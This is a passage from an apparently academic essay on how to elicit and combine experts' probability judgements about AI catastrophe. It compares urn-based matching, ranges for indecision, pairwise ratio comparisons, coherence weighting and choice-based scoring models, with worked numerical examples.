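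A comparativist could try to justify it for beliefs by pointing out that full confidence plays the same role in everyone's decisions. A person who is certain of an event values a ticket on it as much as the prize itself. Elliott agrees, but argues that the same reasoning makes the ranking unnecessary. A person who is 30% confident values the ticket 30% of the way from losing to winning, so every credence can be defined by its role in decisions.

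Elliott's definition, like Ramsey's formula, divides one difference in value by another. The units cancel, so Ann's 30% can be compared with Bob's even if there is no way to compare how much they enjoy a prize. But the definition has the same problem with extinction as Ramsey's formula. For people who are indifferent to everything, Elliott defines a credence by the choices it would lead to if their preferences were different. The same approach could cover extinction, but the credence would then depend on hypothetical choices that nobody can observe. Even if Elliott is right about what credences are, comparisons may be the best available evidence of credences about extinction.

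### Averaging experts' answers

Rankings alone don't contain enough information to calculate an average. In the next table, one expert thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than a catastrophe without AI, and the other thinks the opposite. Each expert's ranking is the same in both versions, but the catastrophe with the higher average probability changes.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
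| Version 1: AI catastrophe | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Version 1: catastrophe without AI | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Version 2: AI catastrophe | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Version 2: catastrophe without AI | 2% | 10% | 6% |

An average therefore needs a number from each expert, all on the same scale. An urn of 100 balls can provide that scale if every expert considers each ball equally likely to be drawn and so treats one ball as a 1% chance. If one expert matches a risk to an urn with 1 red ball and another matches it to an urn with 21, their average of 11% is the chance of drawing a red ball after a coin toss decides which urn to draw from.

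An average can be meaningful without being the best forecast. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds, gives about 5% for the same two experts instead of 11%. Both methods use the same legitimate probabilities, so measurement theory gives no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on which method has been more accurate elsewhere.

Correcting the median requires less information about how respondents use the percentage scale than correcting the mean does. Suppose all of ESPAI's respondents exaggerated small chances in the same way, so that everyone who typed 5% had a credence of 2%, and higher answers still meant higher credences. The order of respondents would stay the same, so correcting the median would only require converting 5% to 2%. Correcting the mean of 16.2% would require converting every answer. But if respondents used the scale in different ways,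 the person with the median answer might not have the median credence. ESPAI could test for this by asking some respondents to match their typed percentage to an urn. If two respondents type 5%, but one stops at 1 red ball in 100 and the other stops at 5, they are using the percentage scale differently.

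## When neither event seems likelier

Someone who answers "neither" in an urn search may be equally confident in the two events, may be unable to notice a small difference in their confidence, or may have no settled comparison between the events. Recording "neither at 10 balls" as a credence of 10% is accurate in the first case and roughly accurate in the second, but in the third it attributes a credence the person doesn't have.

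Konek gives an everyday example of a missing comparison. He considers whether copper will cost more than £2 a pound in 2025 and whether nickel will cost more than £3. He has no opinion about which is likelier, so he isn't more confident of either one, or equally confident of both.

### Adding one red ball

A questioner can test for equal confidence by making one event slightly more likely. Suppose a researcher says neither event seems likelier when comparing an AI catastrophe with drawing a red ball from an urn of 10 red and 90 white balls. The questioner then replaces one white ball with a red one. If the researcher was equally confident in both events, they should now say that drawing a red ball is likelier, because they know 11 red balls give a better chance than 10. With only 9 red balls, they should say the catastrophe is likelier. Philosophers call this a small-improvement test.

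The table shows how three imaginary researchers, who all say "neither" at 10 balls, might answer at other numbers.

| Red balls in 100 | Equal confidence | Difference too small to notice | No settled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 3 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Neither |
| 9 | Catastrophe | Neither | Neither |
| 10 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
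| 11 | Red ball | Neither | Neither |
| 12 | Red ball | Red ball | Neither |
| 30 | Red ball | Red ball | Neither |
| 31 | Red ball | Red ball | Red ball |

The researcher in the last column can't think the catastrophe is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball for every number of red balls from 3 to 30. They would then have to think that drawing one is as likely with 3 red balls as with 30, but they know it is ten times as likely with 30.

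The test also works without an urn. Lowering the price in Konek's claim about copper from £2 to £1.99 makes the claim slightly more likely. If he still has no opinion about which event is likelier, he wasn't equally confident in both before.

Some comparisons a person hasn't made follow from ones they have. Konek imagines a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant thinks door A likelier than door B, and door B likelier than door C, and has no other views. "A or C" must then be likelier than "B or C", even if the contestant hasn't considered it, because adding C to both sides can't change the order. But the contestant's views don't settle whether A is likelier than "B or C", because they fit chances of 60%, 30% and 10% as well as 40%, 35% and 25%. A questioner can point out the first comparison but shouldn't press for an answer to the second. Similarly, a researcher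 who thinks an AI catastrophe less likely than a severe pandemic, and the pandemic less likely than drawing one of 20 red balls, has no reason to stay undecided about whether the catastrophe is less likely than drawing one of 25.

### Differences too small to notice

People can tell 10 red balls from 11 by counting them, but they can confuse similar chances when they judge by eye. On a probability wheel, sectors of 8%, 9% and 10% are about 29, 32 and 36 degrees wide. Someone who notices only differences of 5 degrees or more can't tell 8% from 9%, or 9% from 10%, but can see that 10% is larger than 8%. Seeming the same size is therefore not transitive, although equal confidence has to be.

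Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) works out the theory of such judgements for preferences. Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, with sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. A person who prefers one cube to five can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so they are indifferent at every step, yet they prefer the first cup to the last.

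Luce called the resulting kind of ranking a *semiorder*. Applied to likelihood, it means that each event has a position f on a scale and the person has a fixed threshold δ, so that they judge A likelier than B exactly when

f(A) > f(B) + δ.

With sectors of 8%, 9% and 10% and a threshold of 1.4 percentage points (about 5 degrees), only the 8% and 10% sectors differ by more than the threshold.

Suppes lists the axioms for semiorders that he and Scott published in 1958. One of them is useful for elicitation. If A is noticeably likelier than B, and B is noticeably likelier than C, then any other event must be noticeably less likely than A or noticeably likelier than C. This is because the probabilities of A and C are more than 2δ apart, so no other event's probability can be within δ of both.

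Suppose the undecided researcher easily ranks wheels with sectors of 10%, 20% and 30%. If an AI catastrophe had a place on the same scale, with the same threshold, it would have to seem likelier than the 10% sector or less likely than the 30% sector. The researcher answers "neither" in both comparisons, so the threshold that explains their mistakes about wheels can't explain their indecision about the catastrophe.

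Someone who finds neither event likelier might still have an exact credence in the catastrophe, but perceive it much less clearly than the size of a coloured sector on a wheel. Repeating the question would help to reveal such a faint perception if the choice were between two wheels, since someone who chooses between sectors of 8% and 9% a hundred times will probably pick the larger one more often than not. But someone who answers the same question about a catastrophe a hundred times will mostly be remembering their earlier answers. A questioner therefore can't always tell whether the person perceives an exact credence unclearly or doesn't have one, and in either case a range describes the person's answers better than a single number.

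### Bounds from a coarse scale

Unnoticed differences can add up if a questioner links risks in a chain. If risk A seems as likely as B, B as C, and so on for five links, A and the last risk could be up to five thresholds apart. Suppes (2006), in *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio-scale representations*, avoids this by comparing every object with the same standard. A shopkeeper with a set of weights can place each object in an interval, such as 1.9 to 2.0 grams. If two objects count as equal when they fall in the same interval, then equality is transitive. The results are somewhat arbitrary near the boundaries, since objects of 1.99 and 2.01 grams count as different while objects of 1.91 and 1.99 grams count as the same.

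Suppes applied the idea to belief in 1974. He assumes a finite set of standard events built from n equally likely ones, such as the possible results of drawing one ticket from a hat containing 20. If a researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is likelier than drawing one particular ticket but less likely than drawing either of two, the catastrophe's *lower probability* is 5% and its *upper probability* is 10%. The two are never more than 1/n apart. Suppes thinks it is a mistake to ask for another decimal place within this system.

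The bounds follow rules much like those of ordinary probability. When two events can't both happen, the lower probability that one or the other happens is at least the sum of their lower probabilities, and the upper probability is at most the sum of their upper probabilities. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is between 5% and 10%, and that of a catastrophe without AI is between 10% and 15%. The probability of either kind of catastrophe is then between 15% and 25%, and comparing it directly with the tickets would narrow this range to a single 5-point step.

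These bounds solve the problem of a coarse scale, but they don't represent indecision. Suppes keeps de Finetti's requirement that a person can rank any two events as an axiom, so the gap between the bounds depends only on the number of tickets or balls. With an urn of 100 balls, it would be at most one percentage point. The researcher who is undecided for every number of balls from 3 to 30 violates that axiom, and using an urn with more balls wouldn't help them.

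### The principle of indifference

Someone who can't say which of two events is likelier may feel that the fair answer is 50%. The *principle of indifference* is the corresponding rule that a person with no relevant evidence about which of n possibilities is true should give each a credence of 1/n.

The principle can give conflicting credences because there is usually more than one way to divide the possibilities. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes identical cubes with sides no longer than 2 feet. The sides are either shorter than 1 foot or between 1 and 2 feet, so the principle gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. But the area of a face can be anything up to 4 square feet. If we divide the possibilities by area instead (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square feet), the principle gives each a credence of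 1/4. A cube with sides shorter than 1 foot is the same as a cube with faces smaller than 1 square foot, so the same event gets a credence of both 1/2 and 1/4.

The same thing happens with AI. If the possibilities are "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe", the principle puts the risk at 50%. If they are "AI causes a catastrophe on its own", "people use AI to cause a catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe", it puts the risk at 67%.

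Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, blames the paradox on the assumption that ignorance must be represented by probabilities. Without probabilities, a person can be equally confident in every possibility, however they divide them, without contradicting themselves. Eva points out that this person would be equally confident in both ranges of length and in all four ranges of area. A side shorter than 1 foot is the same possibility as an area under 1 square foot, so it appears in both lists, and the person must be equally confident in everything on either list. But a side of 1 to 2 feet means an area of 1 to 4 square feet, so they are as confident that the area is between 1 and 2 square feet as that it is between 1 and 4. If they were given a ticket that pays $1 million if the area is between 1 and 2, they wouldn't pay a penny to exchange it for one that pays the same amount if the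 area is between 1 and 4. Norton accepts this equal confidence as part of complete ignorance, whereas Eva considers it plainly irrational. Eva's argument is persuasive, because the second ticket wins whenever the first does and in other cases too.

Eva proposes instead that a person without evidence should make *no comparison* between the possibilities. This avoids the strange result because having no comparison isn't transitive. The person can make no comparison between "0 to 1" and either "1 to 2" or "1 to 4", and still think "1 to 4" likelier than "1 to 2". Eva uses four sets of probabilities to show that this pattern is consistent. Each set gives 70% to a different area and 10% to each of the other three. "1 to 4" is likelier than "1 to 2" in all four sets, but the most likely single area differs from set to set.

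The difference between Eva's rule and equal confidence matters for bisection. A researcher who knows little about AI timelines might say that neither "before 2047" nor "not before 2047" seems likelier. If they would say the same about 2038 and 2060, they haven't found a median, and a curve fitted to 2047 would describe a belief they don't have. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, quoted in the collection *indifference principle*, calls it "a cognitive achievement" to reach a position where one can legitimately treat a claim as a known kind of risk. He objects that indifference principles make this achievement trivial.

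### Sets of credences

Many philosophers represent an undecided person by a set of credences instead of one. The person thinks A likelier than B only if A is more probable than B on every credence in the set. The researcher who is undecided from 3 to 30 red balls would have credences from about 3% to about 30%. Konek describes several reasons for allowing such sets, or the incomplete rankings that go with them. One is that they are more realistic, because people lack opinions on many things. Another is that they may be the right response to thin evidence, since an exact credence would suggest information the person doesn't have.

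A set of credences that is too wide makes learning impossible. In an example that Eva takes from Susanna Rinard, either all the marbles in an urn are green or only a tenth of them are. Someone who knows nothing else has a set of credences in "all green" that runs from 0 to 1. They draw a green marble, which ought to make "all green" more credible. Each credence strictly between 0 and 1 does go up, but the set still runs from 0 to 1.

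Eva argues that comparative judgements do better. Before the draw, the person judges "all green, and I draw a green marble" more likely than "a tenth green, and I draw a green marble". After drawing a green marble, they therefore think "all green" is more likely. Eva claims that adding the same judgement to the set of credences wouldn't help, because the set would still run from just above 0 to just below 1. This seems to be a mistake, because if p is the credence in "all green", the judgement requires p > 0.1 × (1 − p), so p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. After a green draw, every credence in the set is above 50%. Someone with a set of credences can therefore learn as well in this case as someone who makes comparisons, provided that both start with the same judgement, though anyone who makes that judgement isn't completely ignorant.

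### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a set of credences. He admits that sets look attractive at first. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Giving a range such as 10% to 80% for the next object being toothpaste seems much more natural than giving an exact credence.

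Elga then offers two bets on some event H, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if H happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and won't change their mind about H in between.

| Credence in H | Expected gain from Bet A | Expected gain from Bet B | Gain from both |
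|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Anyone with a single credence will accept at least one bet, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B is attractive above 40%. But for someone whose credences run from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good on some credences and bad on others. The natural rule is that they may take or leave each one, so they may refuse both and miss the certain $5 gain from taking both. Elga says no perfectly rational person would do this.

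Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The person could bet according to the midpoint of their range, 45%, but they would then value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, which is as oddly precise as the single credence they wanted to avoid. They could narrow their range whenever they act, but then putting on a rain poncho would make them more confident of rain. They could refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that when Bet B arrives, the possible gains and losses are the same as if Bet A had never existed, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to let an earlier plan affect their choice.

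The planning reply is stronger than Elga allows. Of the four possible plans (neither bet, A only, B only, or both), "both" beats "neither" by $5 whatever happens, so the person can rule out "neither" before the first offer without settling on a credence. Someone who makes a plan and keeps it never misses the $5. That is some reason to follow a rule against breaking plans, though Elga compares it to a rule against breaking mirrors. He acknowledges that some theorists defend keeping plans for this kind of reason.

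Other philosophers also reject Elga's conclusion. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler says that Elga hasn't established his claim. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) argues that imprecise credences escape the argument if they are a kind of vagueness, like that of "tall", which has no exact height where it starts to apply.

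If H is human extinction, the two bets don't produce a sure gain, because money matters only if H doesn't happen. In that case Bet A wins $15 and Bet B loses $10, so everyone should accept A and refuse B, whatever their credence in H. A similar problem could still arise with policies. A government that regards each of two safety measures as optional might reject both, even if adopting both would leave it better off whether or not the danger is real.

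Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people. Even if he is right, a questioner who writes down 10% for someone undecided between 3% and 30% misreports what that person thinks.

### Belief and plausibility

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has published a proposal to ask AI experts for more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The *plausibility* is 4/6, because only two are known to be blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, the share of the seen faces that have a star.

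Lohn represents an expert's view of catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1. C is the certainty that it will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). The table shows how very different views can give the same probability.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
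| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

People who give different probabilities can also hold the same belief. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics saw much more evidence against catastrophe. To find out, a questioner would need to ask separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and against it.

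Those are good questions, but the numbers are harder to interpret. A person can check a 3% credence against 3 red balls, but has no similar way to check whether evidence has a strength of 0.001 or 0.01. The formula for probability also divides the ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence, so the very ignorant expert in the table reaches 25% on almost no evidence. With no evidence, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no answer.

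Combining experts' views raises further problems. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If each expert instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI researchers often read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests a third method that works more like an average.

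Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on probability. People may also state belief and plausibility less accurately than probabilities, which they have had more practice with. Lohn mainly wants to describe uncertainty better, and the two extra questions can do that even if nobody combines the answers.

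### Recording both ends

A questioner can use an urn to measure indecision by finding two numbers of red balls instead of a single matching number. The *lower end* is the largest number at which the catastrophe still seems more likely than drawing a red ball. The *upper end* is the smallest number at which drawing a red ball seems more likely. Unless the questioner offers "I can't say" as an answer, people may choose at random to be helpful.

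The table shows both searches for the researcher with no settled comparison.

| Red balls, lower search | Answer | Red balls, upper search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophe | 60 | Red ball |
| 20 | Can't say | 25 | Can't say |
| 10 | Can't say | 40 | Red ball |
| 5 | Can't say | 32 | Red ball |
| 3 | Can't say | 30 | Can't say |
| 2 | Catastrophe | 31 | Red ball |

The questioner records 2 and 31 as the ends of the range. If the ends had been 9 and 11, with "neither" only at 10, the researcher would have passed the small-improvement test and 10% would be a genuine match. A range of a few balls suggests a difference too small to notice, while a range this wide suggests that the researcher has no settled comparison.

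The ends may be imprecise, because someone who is unsure about 30 balls is unlikely to become sure at exactly 31. The questioner can repeat both searches on another day, from different starting numbers, and record how far the ends move. Suppes would expect some movement, because he thinks people construct many of their beliefs when asked about them. He compares beliefs to leaves on a tree, which "tremble and move under even a minor current of information".

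Turning the range back into a single number would hide how wide it is. The midpoint of 2% and 31% is 16.5%, the same as for someone whose range is 16% to 17%. Treating 2% as the belief and 31% as the plausibility gives C = 0.02 and N = 0.69, and Lohn's formula then gives a probability of 2.8%, about a sixth of the midpoint. The researcher's answers give no reason to prefer either figure. For a group, a survey can report the median lower end and the median upper end separately.

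The two ends also show which decisions the researcher's view can support. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%, this researcher should favour it, because even the lower end is above 1%. If another measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10%, the researcher has no settled view on whether to favour it. Recording a credence of 16.5% would have implied that the researcher supported it.

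## Comparing risks in pairs

An urn search compares one risk with a device of known chance. A questioner can instead ask a person to compare the possible outcomes with each other, two at a time. If the person says only which outcome is more likely, the answers give only a ranking, and very different probabilities can produce the same ranking. Por and Budescu (2017), in *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons*, therefore also ask how many times more likely it is. Philosophers dispute what "twice as confident" means, but Por and Budescu's participants were able to answer the question.

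### From ratios to probabilities

Suppose a researcher considers three outcomes for the period up to 2100: no catastrophe, an AI catastrophe, and a non-AI catastrophe. Only the first catastrophe counts, so exactly one outcome must occur. The researcher says that no catastrophe is 20 times as likely as an AI catastrophe and 30 times as likely as a non-AI catastrophe, and that an AI catastrophe is twice as likely as a non-AI catastrophe.

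Each entry in the table is the probability of the row's outcome divided by the probability of the column's. The researcher gave three of these ratios, and the rest follow from them.

| | No catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 1 | 20 | 30 | 8.43 | 92.1% |
| AI catastrophe | 1/20 | 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Other catastrophe | 1/30 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.26 | 2.8% |

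The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the top row's mean is the cube root of 1 × 20 × 30, or 8.43. The means of the three rows add up to 9.15, and dividing each mean by this total gives the probabilities.

To see why this works, suppose the ratios came from exact probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The first row would contain p₁/p₁, p₁/p₂ and p₁/p₃, whose geometric mean is p₁ divided by the cube root of p₁p₂p₃. The geometric means of the other rows have the same divisor, so it cancels out when each mean is divided by their total, leaving p₁, p₂ and p₃.

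Getting probabilities from a table of comparisons is older than this method. *An eigenvalue method of obtaining subjective probabilities* (Yager, 1979) used a different calculation, taken from matrix algebra. The standard eigenvalue calculation gives the same result as geometric means when there are three outcomes, but can differ when there are more.

### Measuring the mismatch

The researcher's answers are incoherent. The researcher judged that having no catastrophe is 20 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, and that an AI catastrophe is twice as likely as a catastrophe with another cause. Those two answers imply that having no catastrophe is 40 times as likely as a catastrophe with another cause, but the researcher said 30.

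The geometric means spread this mismatch evenly over the three answers. The final probabilities have ratios of 18.2, 1.82 and 33.0 instead of 20, 2 and 30, so each answer moves by about 10%. One measure of the incoherence is the natural logarithm of (20 × 2)/30, which is 0.29. It would be zero if the last answer were 40, and 1.39 if it were 10.

The geometric means give the probabilities whose ratios are closest to the stated ones, as measured by the sum of squared differences between their logarithms. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) extends this to cases where some values are known in advance and some comparisons are missing. It treats inconsistency as statistical error, like the scatter of repeated measurements around a true value.

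Any two of the researcher's answers would have been enough to calculate probabilities. The next table shows how much the result depends on which two are used.

| Answers used | No catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Other catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 2 | 93.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| 20 and 30 | 92.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| 2 and 30 | 90.9% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| All three | 92.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |

Longer lists provide many more checks but take much longer to complete. The 24 AI risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues would form 276 pairs, although 23 well-chosen comparisons would link them all.

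### Why a list of risks has no absolute level

If the researcher had compared only the two catastrophes, the answer of 2 would have fitted probabilities of 2% and 1%, or 20% and 10%. The same calculation would have given 67% and 33%, but these are only shares of the total risk, like the AI shares in the LEAP survey.

In the worked example, the comparisons with "no catastrophe" largely determine the overall probability of catastrophe. Doubling the researcher's ratios from 20 and 30 to 40 and 60 would have lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe from 5.1% to 2.6%. These comparisons are probably also the hardest to make. Saying that no catastrophe is 20 times as likely as an AI catastrophe is nearly the same as stating a probability of 5%, so someone who struggles to judge small percentages may also struggle to judge this ratio. The method is more helpful for comparing the two catastrophes.

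Another way to turn comparisons into probabilities is to include an event whose probability is already known or easier to judge. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) calls this a "cornerstone event". An expert assesses its probability separately, then says whether each other event is more or less likely, choosing from nine degrees of difference. In the paper's example, the cornerstone has an average probability of 50%, and the most extreme answers correspond to a probability of 5% or 95% for the other event. Measuring a risk below 1% on a scale like this would require a much rarer cornerstone, perhaps death by lightning.

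### Tests of ratio judgements

Por and Budescu tested their method in two studies. In one, people stated probabilities for combinations of real events, such as a sunny day and a rise in the stock market, and also compared the combinations in pairs. In the other, people learned how often hypothetical pairs of events occurred, then gave both kinds of estimate. In both studies, the probabilities calculated from the ratios in the paired comparisons were significantly more accurate than the directly stated ones.

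*Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events* (Por, 2013) reports four studies in which direct estimates were generally the least accurate and least consistent of the methods compared. In the fourth study, more people reviewed their answers when giving direct estimates than when comparing pairs, but the extra attention didn't make the estimates more accurate. Comparing pairs helped people who were less comfortable with numbers, so the method may be more useful for surveys of the public than for surveys of AI researchers.

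In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, Fan (2019) extended the method to continuous quantities by dividing their range into bins and having people compare every pair. In two experiments, the ratio estimates were more accurate than direct ones and depended less on where the range was divided. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* suggests that people spread probability too evenly over a list because they start by giving each item an equal share and adjust too little.

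Ratio questions would be worth trying in surveys like the Delphi study. An expert could say how many times more likely "severe" harm is than "catastrophic" harm, and the answer shouldn't depend on how many other levels the form lists.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports about as much overconfidence with ratio questions as with direct estimates. People have plenty of experience with sunny days and stock prices, so good results on questions about them are only weak evidence that ratio questions would work for catastrophes.

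Two small exercises with researchers interested in AI or in effective altruism are less encouraging, though both asked about value instead of probability. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, had participants estimate the relative value of AI safety grants twice, once by comparing pairs of grants and once by comparing each grant with a reference grant in its category. In many cases, the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the participants mostly agreed, which Sempere considers only weak evidence of accuracy. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers compared the value of 15 documents, and the same person's answers also varied when similar comparisons were posed differently.

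### Weighting judges by coherence

A group's average can give more weight to people whose own answers are coherent. Suppose Ann gives one kind of AI catastrophe a 5% chance, another kind 4%, and a catastrophe of either kind 12%. If the two kinds can't both happen, the last figure should be the sum of the first two, 9%. The closest coherent answers are 6%, 5% and 11%, each one percentage point from hers. Her incoherence is the distance between the two sets of answers, √(0.01² + 0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.017.

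One common formula gives a person with incoherence ι (the Greek letter iota) a weight of e^(−βι), so a larger β lowers an incoherent person's weight more. Suppose Bob answers 0% to all three questions. His answers are coherent, so his weight is 1 for any β. The table shows the weighted average of Bob's 0% and Ann's corrected 6% for an AI catastrophe.

| β | Ann's weight | Average probability of an AI catastrophe |
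|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.9% |

Bob may have thought hard about the question or not at all, and the formula can't distinguish between these cases.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, tested this kind of weighting by reanalysing two sets of experiments. In one set, 58 students judged groups of related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. In the other, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. The researchers drew simulated groups from these participants and compared weighted averages with ordinary ones. At best, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% for general knowledge and by 38.0% for the turtle problems.

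Collins and colleagues think weighting worked for different reasons in the two tasks. The answers to the turtle problems followed from the statistics and the rules of probability, so people who applied the rules correctly were both coherent and accurate. In the general-knowledge task, coherence helped identify people who knew the facts. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent even if they never think about the rules. Weighting worked better when other topics separated the related statements, probably because people who were guessing couldn't remember their earlier answers well enough to stay consistent.

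Neither explanation fits AI catastrophe very well, because nobody already knows the answer or can calculate it from agreed statistics. Coherent answers can also be useless. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. The largest simulated groups were more likely to include one of these people, which sometimes made the group's answer worse under the harshest weighting.

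There is some evidence from real forecasts, though. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to the people who seemed more credible significantly improved accuracy.

Collins and colleagues found that weights based on coherence on other general-knowledge questions were much less useful than weights based on coherence on the question itself. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting* similarly found a smaller benefit on unrelated questions. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a separate questionnaire to measure people's coherence, but the first two findings suggest that an AI survey should also check coherence on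 its own questions. It could ask for the ratios of 20, 2 and 30 far apart in the survey, so that respondents couldn't multiply the first two answers to get the third.

### Scores from many choices

People may find it hard to say how many times likelier one outcome is than another, even when they have a view on which is likelier. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that it is often easier to say which of two traffic situations is more dangerous than to estimate the probability of a collision in each. An experiment in *What I Disbelieve* (2026) also supports using ranks. Participants' rankings of how strongly they disbelieved each possibility agreed with the true probabilities 56% of the time in one condition and 58% in another, while their numerical estimates agreed only 31% and 34% of the time. However, a percentage probably leaves more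 room for error than a rank.

When there are many such choices, statistical models can turn them into scores. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in 1927. In his model, each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and a person chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If the average impressions are s_A and s_B, and the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of σ, the chance of choosing A is

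Φ((s_A − s_B)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If people choose A 80% of the time, the average impressions are 0.84 standard deviations apart.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing A over B is

a / (a + b),

where a and b are their strengths. If people choose A 80% of the time, A is four times as strong as B. With more than two items, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices.

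Suppose 80 of 100 researchers say an AI catastrophe is more likely than a catastrophic pandemic. The Bradley–Terry model gives the AI catastrophe four times the pandemic's score, but this doesn't mean anyone thinks it is four times as likely. The 80 researchers might give AI 3% and a pandemic 2%, while the other 20 give the reverse. The scores would be the same if the 80 gave AI 30% instead. If all 100 chose AI, the ratio of the scores would be infinite, even if they all thought the probabilities were 2.1% and 2%.

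Converting strengths into ratios of probabilities requires an assumption about how probabilities affect choices. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a person compares the logarithms of their probabilities, with random noise added to each. In one version of their model, the amount of noise is s, and the chance of choosing A over B is

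1 / (1 + (p_B/p_A)^(1/s)).

The ratio of probabilities, p_A/p_B, is then the ratio of strengths raised to the power s. The table shows the probability ratios that the same 80% could correspond to, depending on s.

| Noise (s) | Ratio of strengths | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |

Mikkola and colleagues point out that recovering the probabilities exactly requires knowing the type and amount of noise. They used their method to infer the beliefs of simulated experts from hundreds to thousands of comparisons, but they assumed the noise was known.

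A survey could estimate both the noise and the absolute level of the probabilities by including two events of known probability in the comparisons. Suppose a 1% chance of drawing a red ball from an urn has a strength of 1, a 10% chance has a strength of 16, and an AI catastrophe has a strength of 4. On a logarithmic scale, 4 is halfway between 1 and 16, so the catastrophe's probability is halfway between 1% and 10%, or about 3.2%.

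Estimating probabilities from these scores works only if every comparison is equally noisy. This is doubtful, because people can count red balls but have nothing comparable to count when they judge a catastrophe. If each respondent makes each comparison only once, the "noise" also includes real disagreement between respondents. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking a long list of risks than for estimating how likely any of them is.

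### Predictions and likelihood judgements

The wording of a comparison also affects the answer. Asking people which disaster they *predict* will happen may not reveal which one they think is most likely. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, found that people often don't predict the outcome they consider most likely when its probability is low. For example, they predict an outcome with a 20% chance less often than one with a high chance, even when they know every other outcome is less likely.

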